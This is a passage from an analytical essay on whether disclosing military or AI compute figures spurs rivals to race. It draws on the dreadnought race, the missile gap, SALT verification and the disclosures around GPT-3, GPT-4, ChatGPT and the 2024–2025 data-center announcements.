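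The two influences are harder to separate elsewhere. McKenna attributed even the increase from two ships in 1908 to four firm orders in 1909 to the German acceleration. Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* (1909) shows that when he confirmed the other four in July, he relied mostly on public facts. Italy and Austria had each declared a programme of four dreadnoughts. Britain had laid down eight large armoured ships in three years, and Germany eleven. McKenna discussed German acceleration only when a member asked about it, and by then he could point to a single ship Germany had laid down ahead of its programme.

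This shift might suggest that the secret reports were only a pretext, as some historians have suspected. Seligmann disagrees, and has good evidence. McKenna had strictly opposed naval spending and risked his career by changing sides. An admiral on the Admiralty's board gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague, whom he had no reason to mislead. An internal Admiralty handbook still described the early contracts as fact in 1913. This evidence shows that the Admiralty's leaders believed the reports, but several already distrusted Germany or wanted a larger fleet, which may have led them to assume the worst.

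Grey suggested that the two navies exchange figures on spending and on the progress of each ship, because he thought diplomats' assurances would never remove suspicion. He said that "lack of information may also be a reason for proceeding" with rapid construction.

Germany had told Grey that it would not have 13 dreadnoughts ready before the end of 1912, which is consistent with the ten it had that spring. Grey accepted the statement as sincere. The opposition replied that intentions could change within a week, while a battleship took two years to build. British officials had also just caught Tirpitz doing something he had denied. In November 1910 the German chancellor gave London official completion dates for German ships, but by then Britain had already begun all eight of its own. These accurate figures did little to calm Britain, which could not check the first and received the second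 after ordering its ships.

Germany may not have reacted to British figures at all. According to Grey, Germany's position was that it would build no more if Britain built 100 dreadnoughts and no fewer if Britain stopped. If Germany meant this, no British disclosure could have spurred or calmed it. Britain, by contrast, openly based its programme on what others built, so every German figure mattered. McKenna complained that three years of British restraint had produced no restraint in return.

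The British naval budget kept rising, from £35.1 million in 1909–10 to £40.6 million the next year, the total McKenna presented to Parliament (Hansard, 1910). Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 large modern warships and Germany 17, according to the International Churchill Society (2015).

### Sputnik and the missing missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it used a similar rocket to put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, describes the United States' response: new science and engineering studies, financial help for students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

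Washington reacted to a working rocket rather than a published figure. The nearest equivalent in AI is the release of a strikingly capable model, which rivals can try for themselves.

Soviet leaders made many claims about their missile strength, some of them deliberately deceptive, while keeping the real count secret. Bird and Bird list these claims among the causes of the missile gap, the widespread American belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs. The other causes they name are effective Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis and the real success of the missile tests.

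American agencies tried to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready to launch in mid-1961. Their 1960 forecasts appear in a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later figures in the table come from the joint estimates of the intelligence agencies, which the State Department has since published:

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, 1961 |
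|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |

The large drop in September followed new intelligence. American satellites had begun returning film of Soviet territory in August 1960, and within a year analysts could compare suspected launch sites with the known layout of Soviet test ranges. By the time of the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found only a few sites, and concluded that the Soviet Union had decided to deploy just a handful of its first, cumbersome ICBMs while it developed a smaller one. The same evidence supported their earlier estimate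 of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

As in 1909, officials had forecast what a rival would build from what it could build and might want to build. The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, gave the highest estimates before and after the photographs arrived. Once analysts could count launchers, their forecasts improved a great deal. In 1960 the CIA had predicted 400 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963. In September 1961 the agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers, and a later estimate published by the State Department put the number operational in October 1963 at 105 to 120.

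US estimates no longer showed a missile gap, but the United States continued to build, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs. The September 1961 estimate partly explains this, because the analysts would not project Soviet numbers beyond mid-1963 and thought that the Soviet Union could then add 100 or even 150 launchers a year. They could count existing missiles in satellite photographs, but could not see how many more Moscow might order. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of the build-up, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He was defending his own record, and there were other pressures to build, including an Air Force that had wanted many more missiles and a president who had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

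The United States also disclosed its lead in October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. A year later the two countries were in a crisis over the medium-range missiles that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent to Cuba. Many historians think he sent them partly to defend Cuba and partly because Soviet weakness had been exposed. In March 1963 American analysts wrote in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that they saw no sign of a Soviet attempt to match American numbers, but that Moscow was far from willing to accept inferiority. Within a decade the Soviet Union had more ICBM launchers than the United States.

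After learning that it was behind, the Soviet Union reacted with the weapons it had plenty of and later built more of those it lacked. In some of the game models, a laggard that learns it is behind gives up instead.

### Counting silos for a treaty

The satellites that ended fears of a missile gap later made an arms agreement possible. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of fixed ICBM launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,618, including those under construction.

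Under the agreement, each country would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, with no inspectors on either side's territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hinder the checking through deliberate concealment. This worked because an ICBM silo is large, stays in one place and takes many months to build. By 1963, American analysts had already identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes containing about 220 launchers at various stages of construction.

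Relying on satellites also limited what the two sides could agree on. A satellite could photograph a silo, but it could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside. The agreement therefore froze only launchers, and the number of weapons kept growing as both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each. A limit on training compute could fail in a similar way if developers found other routes to more capable models.

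### Flerov and the missing papers

Secrecy can also tip off a rival. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library to see whether foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found that the American journals contained nothing on nuclear fission and that the leading researchers had all stopped publishing on it.

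They had agreed in 1940 to hold back their results to avoid helping Germany. Flerov guessed that the work had become secret because it had military value. He wrote to officials in Moscow and, in April 1942, to Stalin, arguing that the silence was evidence of intensive work abroad and that the Soviet Union should start its own.

Moscow ordered uranium research to resume that autumn, but Flerov's letter was probably not the main reason. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and Moscow could learn far more from it than from missing articles. Flerov's inference was correct, but its effect is uncertain.

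Flerov also noticed the silence because physicists around the world had been publishing fission results freely until 1940. He could infer from it only that the Americans were probably working on fission, not how large the project was or how close it was to a bomb. Likewise, rivals can learn little from the silence of an AI developer that has never published its compute totals.

### When checking exposes too much

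Rivals seldom agree to exchange verified figures, which is puzzling if Grey was right that such figures calm them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but that monitoring also shows a rival where a country's weapons are and how weak its defences may be. A country will refuse a deal if the inspections needed to enforce it would help an enemy attack.

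Call *c* the least monitoring that would reliably catch a cheat, and *s* the most that a country can permit without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

c ≤ s

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers.

The missile case shows how both quantities can change. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow each other to photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power, and photographs would have revealed both its weakness and its targets. Even in 1961, its few ICBM launchers stood in unprotected sites that an American strike could destroy. By 1972 satellites had made counting easy, which lowered *c*. Both countries also had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines,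 so revealing how many silos they had and where was much less dangerous, which raised *s*.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical and are deeply mixed. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking at algorithms, training data and the way a country deploys its systems, which would reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses. In the terms above, *c* is high and *s* is low.

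Publishing a compute total exposes much less than an inspection would, because it reveals little about method, but it also proves much less. It could also embarrass a developer that is further behind than its investors, customers or job applicants assume. Like Khrushchev in 1955, such a company would have its own reason to prefer secrecy, even if it cited the dangers of a race.

### From navies to companies

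Companies differ from these governments in what they stand to lose. Grey said that the navy was a matter of life and death for Britain, so the government would build whenever it was in doubt. A company that overestimates its rival mostly wastes money, and its investors can object. But executives who believe that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI will win everything may reason much as Grey did.

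Training compute is also a looser guide to strength than a count of ships was. British admirals could compare 16 dreadnoughts with 13 and get a rough idea of who would win a battle. But an AI company can test a competitor's model the day it is released, which a navy could not do with a rival's fleet short of war. The published compute figure should therefore matter less for released models than for those a company keeps to itself or has yet to train.

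AI training is also harder for rivals to observe than missile deployment was. Satellites can photograph data centers as they once photographed silos, but a data center looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did. Plans for a large cluster impress investors and recruits, and a rival may order chips in response to a cluster that is never built. Germany's Fleet Laws were more reliable than a company's announcement because they bound the government to a schedule, but they still left enough doubt about timing to help justify four extra British ships.

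Both races are famous because they involved a scare, so they are a biased sample of how rivals respond to information. Historians give far less attention to Britain's order of two ships in 1908, when ministers still trusted the German timetable, than to its order of eight in 1909.

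## GPT-3's published size and GPT-4's withheld one

OpenAI published the size and training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. Rivals' reactions to the GPT-3 disclosure are unusually easy to follow because, until about 2022, developers described their models in detail and some explained why they chose a particular size.

### A public trend line

OpenAI had called attention to training compute two years before GPT-3. Its *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, as Moore's law describes for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold.

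OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a fuller version of the post, explains how the company made its estimates. When a paper described a system in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it estimated them from the hardware, much as the European Commission's formula does, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

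Most of the data in OpenAI's post came from published papers, so a determined competitor could have drawn much the same chart. But OpenAI turned the scattered figures into a rate of growth and argued that companies could afford to continue. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI's stated purpose was to persuade people to prepare for much more capable systems, but an ambitious rival could read the passage as a reason to invest.

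Training compute fell behind the trend of one doubling every 3.4 months. The largest system in that trend, the Go-playing AlphaGo Zero, used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 300,000 times AlexNet's total. DeepMind published it in October 2017. If the trend had continued, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much compute, or 8 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3, which appeared that month, used 3.14 × 10^23, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Researchers who later extended the data to 2022 put the doubling time at 5.7 months.

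AlphaGo Zero was also a poor guide to language models, because it generated its own training data by playing against itself. The trend was well known, but evidently no one had to keep following it.

### What the GPT-3 paper gave away

GPT-3 was a much larger step for language models than for AI as a whole. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense model. Its training compute was about 9.5 times that of T5-11B, the largest earlier model in the paper's comparison.

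The paper also described much of how GPT-3 was built and trained. It gave the number of layers (96), the width of each layer (12,288), the learning rate and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between adjustments. It reported that about 60% of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a collection of linked web pages, 16% from two sets of books and 3% from Wikipedia. It also explained how the team had filtered the crawl and removed duplicates.

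OpenAI kept the trained GPT-3 model to itself and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model running on the company's computers. The GPT-3 paper named the type of chip, Nvidia's V100, and said that the cluster belonged to Microsoft, but not how many chips OpenAI had used or what the run had cost. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, estimates that the final training run cost $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million.

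Perhaps the most useful news for a rival was that increasing scale still improved models. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and found that prediction error kept falling along the expected curve over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight deviation. Some researchers had doubted that scaling would keep working. Doubling a model's size had recently gained only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, and one group had concluded that further scaling was not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76% on the test without being shown any examples, 8 points above the previous record, and 86% when the prompt included some.

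This resembles the encouragement effect in the contest models, because a company that had hesitated to spend $10 million on a language model now had evidence that the spending would produce results.

### The models that followed

Le Scao, Wang and colleagues collected the published details of GPT-3's successors in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), while designing their own, BLOOM. Most of the compute figures in the table below come from their list, but those for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

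| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.0 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 | 42 | 0.2 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 | – | – |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 | 180 | 0.8 |
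| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 270 | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 325 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1,340 | 1.8 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 8.0 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | – | – |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 | 300–400 (planned) | 1.2 (budget) |

The figure for HyperCLOVA's size comes from an announcement by Naver, a South Korean internet company. The paper Naver's researchers published that September covered versions with up to 82 billion parameters.

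Even with so much published, outsiders disagreed about training compute. Le Scao and colleagues list Gopher at the equivalent of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 5.5 × 10^23. The table uses the larger figure because it fits the formula of six times parameters times tokens.

Three of the ten successors came within 2% of GPT-3's parameter count, and six exceeded it by 17% or more. Developers seem to have been reacting to the published number, though their explanations make this less clear.

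### Matching the number and copying the recipe

Meta used GPT-3's published parameter count as a target. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote that they wanted "to roughly match the performance and sizes of the GPT-3 class of models". Their largest model has the same parameter count, number of layers and width as GPT-3. They say they largely followed GPT-3's published settings to reduce the risk that training would become unstable.

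The published recipe still left Meta with a lot of work. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts during two months of training on 992 chips, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. The model's error repeatedly shot up, and the engineers had to lower the learning rate and resume from an earlier saved copy. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on average when given no examples, but trailed it when the prompts included some.

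Zhang and colleagues complained that only a few well-funded labs had full access to large models, which made it hard for others to study the models' flaws. This was Meta's stated reason for building OPT, and it had little to do with overtaking OpenAI. On this account, OpenAI's refusal to share the model prompted the project, and Meta then used GPT-3's published size as the specification.

AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo matched GPT-3's parameter count and its 300 billion training tokens but had 76 layers instead of 96. Other researchers had calculated that a model of GPT-3's size would work best with about 80 layers.

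BLOOM's 176 billion parameters look like an imitation of GPT-3, but its designers arrived at the number mostly by arithmetic. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a collaboration of hundreds of researchers whose computing came from a French public grant. The grant gave them 384 chips for 18 weeks. After a safety margin, they had a budget of about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. They wanted to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens, so that the less common of BLOOM's 46 human languages would get enough text. Using the same formula as before, with parameters as the unknown:

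3.9 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 400 billion) ≈ 160 billion parameters

3.9 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 300 billion) ≈ 215 billion parameters

Le Scao and colleagues gave the range as 160 to 200 billion parameters. They then tested 20 designs for speed and chose one with 176 billion over a similar one with 178 billion because it ran about 3% faster. GPT-3 influenced the design less directly. The team had set out to build a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and noted that its compute budget was 23% larger than GPT-3's. But the 176 billion figure, which looks copied from GPT-3, came from a fixed grant and a wish for more multilingual text.

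### Who moved first

Rethink Priorities found that the strongest labs were the first to follow GPT-3. This suggests that GPT-3's main effect was not to teach others how to build it, since that should have helped the developers with the least knowledge most. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful outright replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT, took 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also set out to replicate it but had released nothing larger than 20 billion parameters by the time OPT appeared.

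According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but had not realized that models like GPT-3 were useful and that scaling them up brought predictable benefits. Smaller groups were held back mainly by the cost of compute, and then by a shortage of experienced engineers. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up development in these cases, ahead of donated computing and free software.

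These findings are the best evidence of race signaling in the early history of large language models, since the rivals who responded fastest already knew how to build one. Rethink Priorities estimates that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, it would have been about six months before anyone else discovered either the capabilities or the laws. Its range is wide, at 1 to 18 months, and the estimate rests on one researcher's judgment of a few cases.

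DeepMind had also started scaling up language models before OpenAI published GPT-3's size. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, recalled that the people behind Gopher began this work soon after Irving joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added an organizational push. The GPT-3 paper may have helped them get money or attention for a plan they already had.

GPT-3's parameter count in particular probably did not spur rivals. The study credits publicity about what GPT-3 could do, and public excitement grew most after people started posting demonstrations made through the API, some weeks after the paper. Several developers announced models larger than GPT-3 during the year that DeepMind kept Gopher secret, so they were not responding to Gopher's size.

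### Chinchilla and the wrong number to chase

In March 2022 DeepMind reported that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla scored about 68% on multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%. Training the two models took nearly the same amount of compute, 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.5 × 10^23 for Gopher.

Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text. Gopher was trained on about 1.2 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla on about 19. The larger models of the period were trained on too little text for their size.

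They had done so partly because they trusted the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which favored bigger models over more training text. Under those laws, the best use of BLOOM's budget was a model with up to 392 billion parameters, trained on 165 billion tokens. Under DeepMind's new laws, it was about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues, whose work overlapped with DeepMind's, noted that they would have struggled to follow the new laws anyway because they lacked enough good multilingual text.

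Rivals who tried to beat GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were chasing a poor measure of progress. PanGu-α had 18% more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained with a sixth of the compute. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text. Rethink Priorities estimates that a developer following DeepMind's scaling laws could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

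A published figure can thus lead rivals to waste money. This might even be a benefit if the worry is racing, although the same companies would soon spend the same budgets more effectively. Publishing compute totals would have avoided the confusion over PanGu-α, but it would not have shown that Chinchilla was better than Gopher, because their totals were almost identical.

The size of Chinchilla's advantage depended on the test. Zhang and colleagues averaged results on 14 other language tasks, with no examples in the prompt, and found that Gopher and Chinchilla both performed roughly as expected for their parameter counts.

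DeepMind's scaling laws were the more valuable disclosure because every developer could use them to get a better model from chips it already owned.

### GPT-4's missing figures

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it would give more technical details to other outside parties, who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

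Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that week that competition was the more pressing reason for withholding GPT-4's details, and that safety would become a stronger reason as models became more powerful. The safety reason could be that other people might build and misuse a similar model, or that rivals might hurry, and the sentence about withholding details doesn't make clear which.

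In the same report, OpenAI expressed concern about "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the race. They expected that waiting another six months and publicizing the model less than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

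OpenAI asked forecasters about choices such as the timing of the launch, the communications around it and the way the company sold the model, all of which concern a publicly visible product. The report includes no forecast of the effect of publishing the training compute, so OpenAI's research on acceleration does not directly support withholding it. OpenAI added that its forecasting methods were still experimental.

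The report also included many results that a rival could use to judge the frontier. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the same 57-subject exams, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from another developer under the same test conditions. On a simulated bar exam, it scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

OpenAI also showed that it could predict the result of a large run from small ones. It trained models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, measured their prediction error on a collection of its own code, and fitted the curve

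L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. OpenAI made the prediction soon after the main run began, and it was highly accurate.

OpenAI's published chart set GPT-4's compute to 1 and gave all other models' compute as fractions of it. A reader could see that using 10,000 times more compute had produced the predicted results, but not how much compute GPT-4 had used. For a rival deciding whether to commit to a much larger run, knowing that results are predictable could matter more than knowing the size of someone else's run. Emery-Xu and colleagues would also count this predictability as a sign of a decisive race.

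### Guesses, and continued growth

Outsiders immediately began estimating the missing numbers. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared the same month, contains two estimates of GPT-4's size. The larger, about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, comes from applying OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws to the published loss chart, on the assumption that code and ordinary text are about equally hard to predict. By the formula for dense models, such a run would have taken 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, over 9,000 times as much as GPT-3 and nearly six times as much as the largest run known today.

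The same paper treated that much text as implausible and offered a more realistic figure of 1.1 trillion parameters, assuming a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published a detailed account of GPT-4 describing such a design, with about 1.8 trillion parameters and roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

Because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, anyone who relied on published sources had estimates that differed fifteenfold in the first weeks. After four months they had a much more specific account, though still an unofficial one. Competitors with contacts at chip suppliers or among former OpenAI staff may have known sooner. A rival who believed the 17 trillion figure might have given up or panicked over an estimate that OpenAI could have corrected in one sentence.

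Rivals kept scaling after OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size. Grok 4's training run, the record mentioned earlier, used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute and, on SemiAnalysis' figure, about 25 times GPT-4's. Its developer, xAI, was founded only in 2023. Hiding one company's total was therefore not enough to stop others from building larger clusters. Secrecy may still have had an effect, but nobody can observe how fast rivals would have grown if OpenAI had published the number.

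### ChatGPT and Google's alarm

The strongest reaction of the period was to a product, ChatGPT, and came before GPT-4's release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023) as a free chatbot built on an improved version of GPT-3, and did not publish its training compute.

In December 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind.

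Before ChatGPT's release, Google had described LaMDA, a conversational model with 137 billion parameters, and PaLM, which used eight times GPT-3's compute. Google almost certainly had a bigger model than ChatGPT's, so no published figure about ChatGPT's training could have convinced it that it needed one. It learned from ChatGPT's popularity that a chatbot could win users on a scale that might threaten its search business.

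Google also became less cautious after ChatGPT came out. It had not released LaMDA to the public, mainly because of ethical concerns, according to Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer. Bard, which first ran on a version of LaMDA, reached the public within four months of ChatGPT. People who worry about race signaling fear this loss of caution, but here a product caused it rather than a disclosure of training scale.

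OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In the GPT-4 report, it said recent launches had shown that a quiet communications strategy does little to reduce acceleration when people can try new capabilities. The company didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT, which it had introduced modestly as a "research preview", fits.

### The four questions

The first of the four questions is whether rivals changed their plans after the figure appeared. After GPT-3, Meta clearly did, while DeepMind may only have sped up plans it already had. With GPT-4, rivals had no official figure to react to, and Google had reorganized its priorities before the model was public.

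Rivals cited GPT-3's numbers. Meta named GPT-3 as its target, and the BLOOM team used it as a point of comparison. Nobody could cite an official compute total for GPT-4, although a rival could have used an outside estimate just as easily in an internal budget request.

After GPT-3, rivals' parameter counts clustered near 175 billion or rose above it, but their compute ranged from a fifth of GPT-3's to eight times as much, so the evidence that they matched the same quantity is mixed. The BLOOM case is a reason not to infer intent from a near match. The best-resourced developers carried out much larger training runs after GPT-4, but they had been doing so before OpenAI stopped publishing its models' size.

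Rivals could judge GPT-3's abilities through the API, but without the paper its size would have been harder to infer. OpenAI did not confirm which models it was selling there, so Le Scao and colleagues had to guess the sizes of two smaller ones by comparing their test scores with the GPT-3 paper's table of scores by model size. OpenAI published no such table for GPT-4, so although its abilities were equally visible, outsiders could only estimate its scale.

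GPT-3 offers reasonable evidence that disclosure can spur rivals, but only weak evidence that disclosing the size alone did so. The paper released the size, the recipe and proof of success together, and the API then let people see the results. GPT-4 isn't a clean test of withholding the size either, because by 2023 ChatGPT had made language models a much bigger business, and competitors had strong reasons to spend regardless of what OpenAI published.

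### Disclosure since GPT-4

Frontier developers now rarely disclose as much as the GPT-3 paper did. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe public disclosure about the science of AI development as minimal compared with the GPT-3 paper and the scaling laws Google published in 2022. They want companies to resume publishing such findings voluntarily.

They think the commercial and geopolitical risks are manageable, because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general relationships between compute, data, design and capability. They argue that the public interest in more specific information about how far a company has automated its own research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They would keep some details of new breakthroughs private, and they advise against a law forcing companies to publish their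 technical findings.

Their argument is mainly about whether disclosure would change who is ahead. A company can know the general laws as well as its rivals do and still not know how much the leader plans to spend on its next run, the figure most likely to affect the company's own budget.

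## Stargate and DeepSeek in January 2025

By 2024, frontier developers that kept the compute of their training runs secret were still announcing how many chips they owned and how much they planned to spend. They usually did so before training the models the chips were for, when the news is most useful to rivals. Two spending figures made headlines within a week of each other in January 2025. OpenAI and its partners promised $500 billion for data centers, and investors were alarmed by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had estimated the cost of training a strong model at under $6 million.

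### Chip counts in 2024

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company would own about 350,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of the year, or nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents counting its other chips. That total covered the whole company, which also uses chips to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, so rivals could infer from it how large a training run Meta could do, but not how large a run it was planning. At the speeds in the earlier worked example, 350,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days.

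Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave a figure for a single cluster, which is a better indication of training scale. Its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, had 100,000 H100s. xAI had trained its previous model, Grok-2, on only about 15,000, according to Fortune (2024), and Musk expected the next model to be the most powerful AI in the world by December. He also said that xAI had built the cluster in four months, but The Information, a technology news site, warned that this might not be completely true.

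In *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals*, published in The Information, Anissa Gardizy reported that xAI's cluster had stunned rivals and was "fueling a race to supersize data centers by OpenAI and others". The Decoder, relaying The Information's sources, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was worried that Microsoft couldn't deliver servers fast enough to keep OpenAI ahead of xAI. Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would look for computing power elsewhere.

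This is one of the clearest reported cases of race signaling between AI companies, because a named executive worried about a rival's cluster and then sought more servers. But the evidence that the cluster prompted the search is incomplete. OpenAI had signed its first deal with Oracle, another cloud provider, in June 2024, before Colossus was running. Friar complained to shareholders only that Microsoft was too slow, and OpenAI needed servers for its customers as well as for training. Musk's cluster may have added urgency to a search that had already begun.

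On an earnings call in October 2024, Zuckerberg said that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, bigger than anything he had seen reported from anyone else. In December the Greater Memphis Chamber, a local business group, said that xAI planned to expand Colossus to at least one million chips, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *Elon Musk's xAI Plans Massive Expansion of AI Supercomputer in Memphis*. The announced numbers rose quickly, though companies can announce planned chips without having bought them.

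Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor, was less impressed. He told The Information that a cluster of 100,000 H100s was "table stakes" for what Musk wanted to build, meaning the minimum needed to compete. As an investor in a rival, Hoffman had reason to play the figure down. But if other developers believed him, smaller companies faced pressure to reach a minimum of 100,000 chips, rather than to beat the leader.

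### The Stargate announcement

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, OpenAI's leaders and their partners announced Stargate at the White House. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, beginning with $100 billion immediately. The initial shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Emirati investment firm MGX. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

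The post gave no figure for electrical power. In September, when the partners added five sites, SoftBank (2025) published a joint release that referred to the "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January". At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI gives for the New Carlisle data center, 10 gigawatts would run about 6.4 million H100-equivalents, which together could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 11 hours. No developer would use them all for one run, because much of the capacity would go to serving customers. Rivals could therefore learn from the figure how much computing capacity OpenAI might one day have, but almost nothing about its next model.

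Competitors could have anticipated much of this. The Information reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. According to Bisnow, a property news outlet, OpenAI's June 2024 deal with Oracle covered hundreds of megawatts at a site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI later considered leasing the whole complex, up to 2 gigawatts. In July, Altman told technology executives that he wanted to set up companies that would use outside money to buy land and power and build data centers, a plan close to Stargate. Construction in Texas had already started when OpenAI announced the project.

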